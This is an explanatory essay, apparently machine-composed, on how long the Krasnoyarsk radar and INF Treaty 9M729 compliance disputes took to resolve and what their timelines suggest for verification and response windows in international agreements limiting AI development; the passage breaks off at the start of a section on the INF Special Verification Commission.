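# How long past arms control compliance disputes took to resolve, and what that means for AI agreements

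## What a compliance dispute is and how its length is measured

A compliance dispute is a disagreement between parties to an agreement over whether one of them has broken it. Arms control, in which rival states promise each other to limit or give up certain weapons, has produced many such disputes. The practical question in each is how long it takes for anyone to respond after one state catches another breaking an agreement.

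Strategists asked a version of this question before most of the treaties existed. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After detection—what?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé wrote there that a state contemplating cheating will plan to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction as well as to hide. Delay helps the state do all of this. A penalty imposed after the violator has finished the forbidden weapon can still punish, but it cannot stop the weapon from being built.

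Four disputes have records detailed enough to date each stage: the disputes over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk (1983 to 1990), Russia's 9M729 cruise missile (2013 to 2019), Iran's nuclear safeguards (2002 to 2006, and again from 2019 to 2025) and the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran (2020 to 2025). Their timing also interests researchers who are drafting agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and looking to nuclear arms control for precedents. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that harmful defection from an AI agreement would be much more likely unless states could catch defectors quickly and reliably.

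### Five dates

Onset is the date the disputed activity began, such as the day builders broke ground at a banned installation. Other governments often learn this date only years later. Detection is the date another party, or an inspectorate, first had evidence of the activity. Accusation is the date a party first raised the charge with the suspected state. The formal finding is the date a government or an international body officially determined that a party had broken its obligations. The outcome is the date the dispute ended, in whichever sense of "ended" applies.

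A government can detect a possible violation long before it accuses the other state. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes compliance assessments as almost always a matter of judgement. The data may be ambiguous, the treaty text may be vague, and political considerations sometimes decide the matter. This assessment takes time and happens mostly out of public view. Governments also tend to raise a charge privately before they publish it, so the accusation has two possible dates. The private date is the better choice because the accused state could have responded from then on.

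The measured length of a dispute depends heavily on which dates are chosen. In an invented case, two states, Norland and Sudland, agree not to build factories for a certain missile, and Norland breaks the agreement.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Norland starts building a factory | Onset |
| January 2004 | A Sudland satellite photographs the site | Detection |
| January 2007 | Sudland raises the matter with Norland in private | Accusation |
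| January 2008 | Sudland's government declares Norland in violation | Formal finding |
| January 2009 | Sudland imposes sanctions | Outcome, if a response counts |
| January 2010 | Norland demolishes the factory | Outcome, if only the end of the violation counts |

The dispute lasted two years if counted from the accusation to the sanctions, and ten if counted from the first building work to the demolition. Both figures are correct. The first measures how fast Sudland acted once it had decided to complain. The second measures how long Norland's violation lasted, or perhaps seven years does, if the factory took three years to build and could make no missiles before then. The four years between onset and detection reflect the quality of Sudland's satellites, and the three between detection and accusation reflect the habits of its government. A faster consultation procedure could not have shortened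 either period.

### What "resolved" can mean

Writers call a dispute resolved when the violation has ended, when the other side has responded to it, or when the agreement has collapsed. Only the first is a remedy. Responses such as sanctions and withdrawal may leave a prohibited installation in place.

If Sudland had left the agreement in January 2009 instead of imposing sanctions, the dispute would have ended then, because there would have been no agreement left for Norland to break. It would again have lasted two years, counted from the accusation, but Norland would still have its factory.

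Iklé, as Roberts recounts, distinguished two kinds of response to a violation. Restorative measures return the injured state to the military position it would have held without the agreement, and punitive measures go further. He doubted that restoration would deter much, because a violator gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, which he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Restoration can still protect the injured state even while the violation continues, so the record should list the date of an effective response separately from the date of the remedy.

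### Elapsed time and procedural minimum

Elapsed time is the calendar time that a stage, or a whole dispute, took. The procedural minimum is the shortest time in which the agreement's rules allowed a party to reach a given outcome. Elapsed time is longer than the minimum because governments delay while they gather more evidence, persuade allies, wait for an election, or hope that the other side will back down.

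If the missile agreement let either party leave on six months' notice, Sudland could have left by July 2004, six months after its satellite found the factory. In the version where it left in January 2009, five years had passed since detection. The notice clause required only six months of that delay, and Sudland chose the rest, so removing the clause would have shortened the delay by at most a tenth.

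Drafters can set such a minimum with the speed of the technology in mind. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, based on how long data centres take to build. He imagines a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, that obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took around four months, and the members would need to be free of their own limits by the time the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

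A minimum time applies only to a particular outcome. Sudland's six-month minimum applied to withdrawal and did not affect how soon Norland would demolish its factory.

### Where states take a dispute

A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties discuss compliance by consensus, with no judge and no vote. The United States and the Soviet Union created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, under their 1972 agreements, and their later treaties had similar bodies. Each side monitored the other with its own tools, such as satellites, which the treaties call national technical means. It then reached its own verdict and took its complaint to the commission, which could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). A settlement therefore depends largely on whether both governments want one. Podvig and Woolf describe a case from 2007, when Russia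 tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared the result a new type, the RS-24. The START treaty barred extra warheads on existing types, and inspectors had to be able to tell a new type from an old one, but these two missiles were essentially identical. The United States chose not to press the point, and the commission agreed that a red-painted box on the missile's container would mark the difference. This let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. Because nobody made an accusation, the case was not a compliance dispute and has no length to measure.

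An international inspectorate with a political board divides the work between technicians and governments. The main example here is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. States declare what material they hold and where, and inspectors measure it and monitor the sites. To find secret sites, the agency also uses tips from national intelligence services, as Baker explains. The inspectors report their findings to the Board of Governors, which is made up of member governments. The Board decides whether the findings amount to non-compliance, which the IAEA defines as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. It can report a case to the UN Security Council, whose members Roberts describes as the court of last resort under several treaties. A board can find against a state that denies everything, which a commission working by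 consensus cannot do. But its members first have to agree among themselves, and they bring their own interests to the decision.

An automatic trigger is a consequence that the parties set out in advance and that takes effect a fixed period after a complaint unless someone stops it. The main example is snapback, the rule in UN Security Council Resolution 2231 that restored earlier sanctions on Iran 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted otherwise. It backed up the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In most forums delay favours the accused, because nothing happens until other governments agree to act. Under an automatic trigger, the accused must instead find someone willing and able to halt the process. The trigger speeds up only the last stage of a dispute, because a government must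 still detect the violation and decide to complain. The response that follows may not remedy the violation.

### What an AI agreement would restrict

An agreement to limit AI development would mostly restrict the inputs to advanced AI systems. The main input is compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory uses.

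*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It would prohibit any training run, the computation that produces a new model, of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. To make the limits checkable, the agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

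Finke, who assumes an agreement that caps compute, points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under the cap. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, which the parties would check through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Nobody has settled which research an agreement should forbid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance but deliberately leaves that question open. This will make violations harder to date. Forbidden research might also begin in an informal conversation, so its start would be harder to date than that of an oversized training run.

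### Breakout time and the response window

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to go from its permitted position to the capability that the agreement exists to prevent.

In nuclear policy, "breakout time" usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* stresses that the count stops there, while the uranium is still a gas. Turning it into metal, building a weapon around it and fitting the weapon to a missile would take several months or longer. The usual figures also assume that the state uses its declared plants, although US intelligence long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route sometimes called "sneak-out".

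Iran's breakout time was about two to three months before the JCPOA negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association (2024), and the agreement stretched it to at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) cites Jon Wolfsthal, a National Security Council official under President Obama, who wrote that the goal of the one-year period was to leave enough time for an international response.

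The end point of breakout time is much harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA can treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Gan uses a relative measure instead. If two countries pause while one is ahead, the follower's breakout time is how long it would need, working in secret, to reach the level at which the leader stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that breakout times may be very short, even with limited compute, once AI systems can automate AI research. States might then have to delete such systems, but this remedy would be harder to verify than the removal of a radar, which satellite images can confirm, because copies of a deleted model may survive.

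Breakout time sets the response window, the time other parties have to detect a violation and act on it before the violator's gain becomes decisive. Detection and response together must take less time than breakout, a condition Gan states formally. If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors discover a violation in month five, their governments have seven months to respond. If those governments take nine months to consult and act, they will be two months too late. The inspectors would have had to discover the violation by month three to give them enough time.

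The IAEA estimates that a state with every other component ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon parts in seven to ten days, or in three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objected that seven to ten days is too short for the agency's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to follow.

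How long a response takes also depends on its type. Finke describes two possibilities for AI. The parties could use sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, as under other treaties, or they could set up a technical arrangement in which they hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. In Gan's model, the injured country restarts its own development. This is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and the model partly resolves Iklé's doubt about such measures. Both countries prefer the pause to a race, so a country caught cheating loses the benefits of the pause, and the threat to restart can deter cheating if detection is likely enough.

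American and Soviet negotiators sought to detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Podvig and Woolf judge that many conceivable violations would have had little military use, because they probably would not have upset the nuclear balance. A dispute could therefore drag on without putting either side in much danger. That might not be true of an AI agreement. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, agreements that relied on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if states believed that even a short violation at scale could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

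## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1990

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction in central Siberia, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. The United States charged that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. Soviet officials denied the charge for six years. In September 1989 they promised to take the radar down, and they began doing so in May 1990, almost seven years after the satellite photographed it.

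### What the treaty allowed

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range ballistic missiles. Each country could defend two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, and neither could build a defence of its whole territory. Michael Krepon explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that both countries were accepting their own vulnerability, and that they could not later have made deep cuts in their missiles without doing so.

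Radars needed special rules because ones that look similar can do different jobs. An early-warning radar spots missiles as they approach. A battle-management radar works out where each warhead is heading and guides interceptors towards it. Either can be a phased array, a fixed bank of thousands of small transmitters that can track hundreds of objects at once. Such radars take years to build, while interceptors need much less preparation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the negotiators were concerned that a country could build the radars first and then add the interceptors quickly. Limiting radars would give the other side years of warning.

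Article VI(b) therefore banned new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward cannot follow missiles after they fly past it, so it cannot guide interceptors over the country's interior. An agreed statement attached to the treaty also permitted large phased-array radars at authorised missile-defence sites and test ranges, as well as those used for verification or for tracking objects in space. It did not restrict where space-tracking radars could be built.

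The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced northeast, towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. If it was for early warning, it broke both parts of the rule. The distances come from the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions that President Reagan approved for American negotiators in 1988.

Krepon's account of why the radar was built near Krasnoyarsk draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The Soviet military wanted to watch for missiles coming from the northeast. At a legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, crews would have had to build in brutal weather with no infrastructure. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland. Officials could tell the public that the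 radar was for tracking objects in space, a claim Krepon calls "not entirely false".

### The space-tracking claim

The two governments first argued over this claim in 1983. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article, described the exchange from a secret American report. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet representative, said that the radar would monitor the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft. His American counterpart, General Richard Ellis, replied that, given its location and orientation, it could not monitor their launches or landings. It also resembled radars that Soviet officials had described as early-warning stations, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

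The State Department instructions of 1988 added that the antenna's angle suited long-range watching of the horizon, which early warning requires, and not the sky overhead. The radar might sometimes have tracked satellites in medium and high orbits, but other Soviet radars could do this better. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the Krasnoyarsk radar could see less than 10% of the satellites then in orbit.

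The federation nevertheless found the Soviet explanation "fairly credible". Its analysts, John Pike and Jonathan Rich, pointed out that the site was also poor for early warning, since a radar on the Arctic coast would have given several more minutes' notice of an attack. They concluded that the radar was meant to aim anti-satellite weapons, which would have counted as space tracking. They dismissed the idea that the builders had wanted to avoid the Arctic, because Soviet crews had plenty of experience there. Savel'yev and Detinov's account suggests that avoiding the Arctic was the main reason for choosing the site.

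### From construction to a formal finding

Sources disagree about when the project began, partly because they date different events. Podvig, in a separate history of the Russian early-warning system, traces the decision to September 1979, when the Soviet government approved a new series of radars. According to *Soviet Radar Site*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times article, American analysts thought planning must have started by mid-1978. The Federation of American Scientists placed the start in the mid-to-late 1970s. In a classified report, the CIA compared the site with similar ones and estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years by July 1983, which would put the start of construction in the first half of 1981.

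Detection therefore took 24 to 30 months. The radar was so large that the Soviet foreign minister later compared it to the Egyptian pyramids, but cloud and the long Arctic night delayed its discovery, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Federation of American Scientists dates the discovery to early 1983, while the CIA report and most later accounts give July.

American officials began raising the radar with the Soviet side within weeks, that same July. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the forum the two countries used for such complaints, Ellis asked for construction to stop until they had settled the matter. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless".

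The formal finding took longer. In January 1984, six months after detection, the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. It dropped the words "almost certainly" in February 1985, 19 months after detection. No other government had to agree to either statement.

The public charge came soon after Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend American territory against missiles, which was itself incompatible with the treaty. Podvig and Woolf write that the charge helped the administration answer SDI's opponents. But people who had no wish to help SDI also believed the charge. Krepon lists several prominent supporters of arms control who called the radar a violation, among them the former defence secretary Robert McNamara. On 6 May 1987 the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0 for a resolution that also called it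 a violation, according to a presidential report in the Reagan Library (1987).

### Why the Commission could not settle it

The Standing Consultative Commission consisted of a delegation from each government, led by a commissioner. It normally held two sessions a year and kept its exchanges confidential. It handled complaints about compliance as well as ambiguous situations, procedures for dismantling weapons, and proposed amendments, according to the treaty summary by NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

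The Commission had handled smaller matters. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that, for every activity the United States had raised there, either the Soviets had stopped or new information had resolved the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Reagan, thought that Carter's officials had accepted violations. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Commission was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", and that the problem now was violations.

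Technicians had little to work out in the Krasnoyarsk case because both sides knew where the radar stood and which way it faced. They disagreed about its purpose, and the Commission had no judge to rule on that. Compromise was also harder than it would be over the RS-24 missile two decades later, when a red box on a container satisfied both governments. The United States insisted that the radar be dismantled, and the Soviet Union would not admit that it was illegal.

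Washington also had little faith in the Commission. Everard writes in *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* that the administration played down the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of cheating made useful dialogue there even harder. In 1988 American officials argued that the treaty's five-yearly review conference made the Commission's second session that year unnecessary. They told their delegation to the review conference to avoid technical discussions and not to negotiate over the outstanding violations. More frequent sessions would probably have changed little, since at its normal rate the Commission would have met about a dozen times between the accusation and the Soviet promise.

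The Commission's talks did weaken the Soviet case. Podvig and Woolf, citing an interview with Viktor Koltunov, Russia's representative at the Commission, report that the Soviet delegates had to concede that the radar would be poorly suited to tracking objects in space. Their government kept to its official position anyway.

### What Moscow knew, and what it offered

In an internal note of 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into Soviet territory (Katayev, 1986). He also wrote that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space tracking and did not accept them. The Soviet Union publicly admitted the violation 34 months later.

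Some Soviet leaders must have known long before Katayev wrote his note, since those who chose the site had a cover story ready. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze said in 1989 that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station" (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times). Katayev's note makes it hard to believe that officials spent all that time establishing the facts. For at least the 33 months before the promise, the Soviet government was deciding whether to give way and what it could get in return.

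The Soviet Union made its first conciliatory gesture in September 1987, when it let three members of the US Congress visit the site and film the empty interiors. The visitors largely agreed that the radar would not work for battle management, but they said its location and direction conflicted with the ABM Treaty and doubted it would be much use for tracking satellites.

Construction stopped in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times report of Shevardnadze's admission dates the halt to October 1988, probably by mistake, because Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert, had told reporters in July 1988 that work had stopped "last October". American documents from that summer also mention Soviet claims of a halt.

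In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials drafted a settlement under which the Soviet Union would mothball the radar if the United States did the same with two of its own, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*). They argued that the American radars broke the treaty because they stood outside American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising older radars. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, thinks that histories of the dispute should give the Soviet complaint more attention. Podvig and Woolf grant that it had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union never managed to trade it for the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk.

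As a last resort, the officials also proposed that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. Karpov made a similar offer in public on 19 July 1988, asking the United States to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* described this as a reaction to a White House meeting on 6 July, where three of the five main participants had urged Reagan to declare the radar a "material breach". The meeting may explain the timing of the offer, but it cannot explain the terms, because Soviet leaders had considered them eight months earlier.

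A material breach is a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. By declaring one, the United States would have claimed the right to suspend some or all of the treaty. Powell summarized the arguments for Reagan before the meeting in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Supporters of a declaration said that it was the only honest course, and that if the administration would not act on such a clear case, later administrations could hardly act on less clear cases. Opponents replied that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, so the United States would look weak by declaring a breach and then doing nothing. Reagan compromised by making the radar the main subject of the review conference and ordering a study of possible responses.

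The Geneva conference ended without a settlement on 31 August 1988. The United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

Moscow then tried to save the building by changing its use. In September Gorbachev offered to turn it into an international space research centre, and in October his government announced that it was transferring the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). When experts from both sides met on 31 October, the Soviet team still denied any violation but offered to install American computer parts that could not process early-warning data in real time. The American team wanted the transmitter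 and receiver buildings and their foundations destroyed, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*.

Reagan left office without declaring a material breach. Two days before his term ended, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to declare one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the entry.

In September 1989 Gorbachev promised in a letter to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. That month Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar and that the Soviets had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. He admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament on 23 October. American officials saw the first evidence of dismantling in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*.

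| Date | Event | Months from detection |
|---|---|---|
| September 1979 | Soviet government approves the radar | 46 before |
| January to July 1981 | Construction begins, by the CIA estimate | 24 to 30 before |
| July 1983 | Satellite detects the radar, and the United States raises it | 0 |
| January 1984 | United States calls it "almost certainly" a violation | 6 |
| February 1985 | United States calls it a definite violation | 19 |
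| December 1986 | Katayev records the violation internally | 41 |
| September 1987 | Three members of Congress visit | 50 |
| October 1987 | Soviet Union halts construction | 51 |
| July 1988 | Soviet Union makes its conditional offer | 60 |
| August 1988 | Review conference fails | 61 |
| September 1989 | Gorbachev promises unconditional dismantling | 74 |
| October 1989 | Shevardnadze admits the violation in public | 75 |
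| May 1990 | Dismantling begins | 82 |

The longest stage was the 55 months between the definite American finding of a violation and the unconditional promise to dismantle the radar. Dismantling began eight months later, about nine years after the violation started. These figures stop at the first day of demolition, so the full remedy took longer.

### How much the radar mattered

Many experts thought at the time that the radar had little military value. The CIA judged that it was for early warning. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, told Congress that it was "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, so some intelligence analysts doubted that it would be much use in a missile defence (Gordon, 1986, *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*). In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet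 harmed American security. Podvig later judged that even the gap in coverage that the radar would have closed was not serious, because only Trident I missiles on American submarines in the Pacific could have come through it, and they were unsuitable for a disarming first strike.

Others disagreed. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the inland site had reduced Soviet warning time by at least six minutes and that it lay near important missile bases. They took this as strong evidence that the radar was for battle management. Most of the officials whose views Powell summarised made a more careful argument that did not depend on what the builders intended. They said the treaty restricted these radars to ensure years of warning before a nationwide defence could appear, and construction at Krasnoyarsk had already used up some of that time.

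Press reports in 1985 expected the radar to start operating in 1987 or 1988. On that schedule, it would have been running before Gorbachev promised to remove it, but construction fell far behind. At the experts' meeting in October 1988, a year after the halt, a Soviet delegate said that finishing the radar would take another three or four years. Two similar stations, at Pechora and Gabala, had opened five years late. Slow Soviet construction was part of the reason the United States could tolerate a long dispute.

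### What ended the dispute

The usual explanation is that the United States refused to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons, until the radar was gone. American officials reportedly also warned that the Senate would be reluctant to approve the treaty if the radar remained. When dismantling began, Soviet and American officials described it as an attempt to clear the way for START.

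But the United States had linked the radar to new agreements for years without getting its way. In 1985 Lieutenant General John Chain, a State Department official, said that talks on defensive and space weapons would be difficult unless the two sides resolved the issue. The United States also did not withhold every agreement while the radar stood, since Reagan signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The threat to withhold START could influence only a Soviet government that wanted the treaty. Gorbachev wanted it because nuclear disarmament was an important part of his programme.

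According to Stefanovich, another motive for Moscow to give way, and one of the main ones, was to stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty, which would have cleared the way for SDI. The ten-year condition in the 1987 proposal fits this explanation well. But by September 1989, Gorbachev had dropped the condition without getting the promise he had asked for. Perhaps START had come to matter more to him, or perhaps he thought removing the radar was now the best way to protect the ABM Treaty.

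American pressure and Gorbachev's priorities were probably both necessary. If the United States had been willing to sign START anyway, Gorbachev would have had less reason to make a humiliating admission, and a leader who did not want START could have kept denying the violation. The clear evidence also helped. Podvig and Woolf contrast this case with the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, in which the two governments never agreed on the basic facts.

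### Six months to leave

The ABM Treaty's withdrawal procedure would have let the United States leave in as little as six months, whereas it waited 74 months for an unconditional promise. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Notice given in July 1983 would have taken effect in January 1984, the month in which the administration first told Congress about the radar. The United States eventually withdrew for reasons unrelated to the radar. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

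Leaving the treaty in the 1980s would have had drawbacks for the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department argued in 1988 that the United States had no current project that the treaty forbade, whereas the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence relatively quickly once the limits were gone. Withdrawal would also have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal. The treaty set no deadline for removing a radar built in violation of its terms.

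## The 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty, 2013 to 2019

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, a response it had decided against in the Krasnoyarsk case. American officials first complained to Russia in private in May 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Russia never gave up the missile. It deployed the first units in about December 2016, while the two governments were still talking, and has since fired the missile at Ukraine.

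### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered nuclear and conventional missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. Ground launchers are mobile and fairly easy to hide. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019).

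Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors could visit the other's declared missile sites at short notice and keep a permanent watch outside one assembly plant. These rights expired on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Rose Gottemoeller, who handled the dispute at the State Department until 2016, wrote in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2020) that the lack of inspections had left the treaty vulnerable to violation. Inspectors might have missed the 9M729 anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, they could visit only sites that the treaty designated.

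The INF Treaty let a country test a naval or air-launched cruise missile from land, over any distance, if it used a fixed launcher at a test site and kept that launcher only for tests. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly before it ran out of fuel, even if nobody had seen it fly that far. A single test seldom reveals this maximum, because a cruise missile can change direction or come down early. Observers also have to estimate the missile's weight and fuel load.

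### How Russia hid the missile's range

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to reporters in November 2018, gave the most detailed official American account. According to Coats, Russia began developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if testing a naval weapon. It then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as if testing a permitted short-range weapon. Together, the tests proved that the missile could fly well over 500 kilometres and that it worked from a mobile launcher.

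Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, so American analysts had to establish that the same missile had flown in both. This was harder because the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles that its designer, the Novator bureau, was developing at the time, and because Russia was testing permitted missiles at the same site.

Russia disputes this account. According to Coats, it has refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

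### Five years from the first test to the first complaint

Russia began flight-testing the missile in 2008. Gottemoeller told a House committee in 2015 that the United States had known from the start that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but learned only later in the tests that it was ground-launched. In her 2020 article, she wrote that officials learned of the violation after 2010. The Obama administration raised its concerns with Congress in late 2011, with Russia in May 2013 and with its NATO allies in January 2014.

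Detection has no single date, because the United States had the first piece of evidence in 2008 but did not recognise what it meant until two or three years later.

Some members of Congress suspected that the administration had kept quiet for political reasons. In 2014 Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether it had delayed telling Congress to keep the missile from interfering with the Senate's debate on New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought analysts had probably needed data from more than a few launches to be confident. Coats's description of the split tests supports this explanation for the years up to 2011, but less so for the roughly 18 months between the briefings to Congress and the first complaint to Russia.

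The United States first made that complaint to Russia privately in May 2013, 14 months before it made the charge public in July 2014. The May 2013 date comes from the Congressional Research Service, which cites press reports. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson (2019), in *The Future of Arms Control Post-Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, told the Senate that officials had raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. The State Department's July 2014 report also mentioned talks with Russia during 2013. A NATO factsheet, *The INF Treaty*, says that the United States first raised its concerns with Russia in July 2014, but that is the date of the public charge.

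### The evidence the United States withheld

The State Department's July 2014 finding did not name the missile or describe the evidence. The department repeated the finding in 2015 and 2016 and added little.

This left outside experts to guess which missile it meant. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile fired from the Iskander launcher. Others suggested the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia had tested over both intermediate and intercontinental distances. Still others thought Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a fairly technical offence. American officials rejected all three theories without identifying the right missile.

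The United States had a reason to be discreet, because details that would have convinced a sceptic might also have helped Russia hide its next missile. According to Coats, Russian officials responded to the complaints by demanding more information in order to learn how the United States had detected the violation.

In private the Americans gave Russia more detail. The State Department's 2017 report listed what they had shared, including the test coordinates, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher. Gottemoeller raised the missile with her Russian counterparts more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, and they never acknowledged that it existed.

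Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, named the missile in a speech on 29 November 2017, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported. Russia then admitted having a missile called the 9M729 but said it could not fly a prohibited distance. The admission came about 54 months after the first private complaint and 40 months after the public finding.

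If the United States had published the missile's name in 2014, Russia could not have kept denying that the missile existed, but the violation would probably have continued. Russia already had enough information to work out which missile the Americans meant, and when it dropped one denial it made a different one.

Secrecy may have done more to slow the allies. NATO governments received their first briefing in January 2014, but in July 2018 they would still say only that Russia appeared to be violating the treaty. That October, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg called a violation "the most plausible assessment". The allies endorsed the American finding without reservation on 4 December 2018, 59 months after the first briefing. By then they also had a diplomatic reason to endorse it, since they wanted the United States to postpone its withdrawal.

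### Five days in the Special Verification Commission

The INF Treaty had its own consultative commission, the Special Verification Commission. Either side could call a session, which the other had to attend. By 2013, the Commission had not met since 2000.

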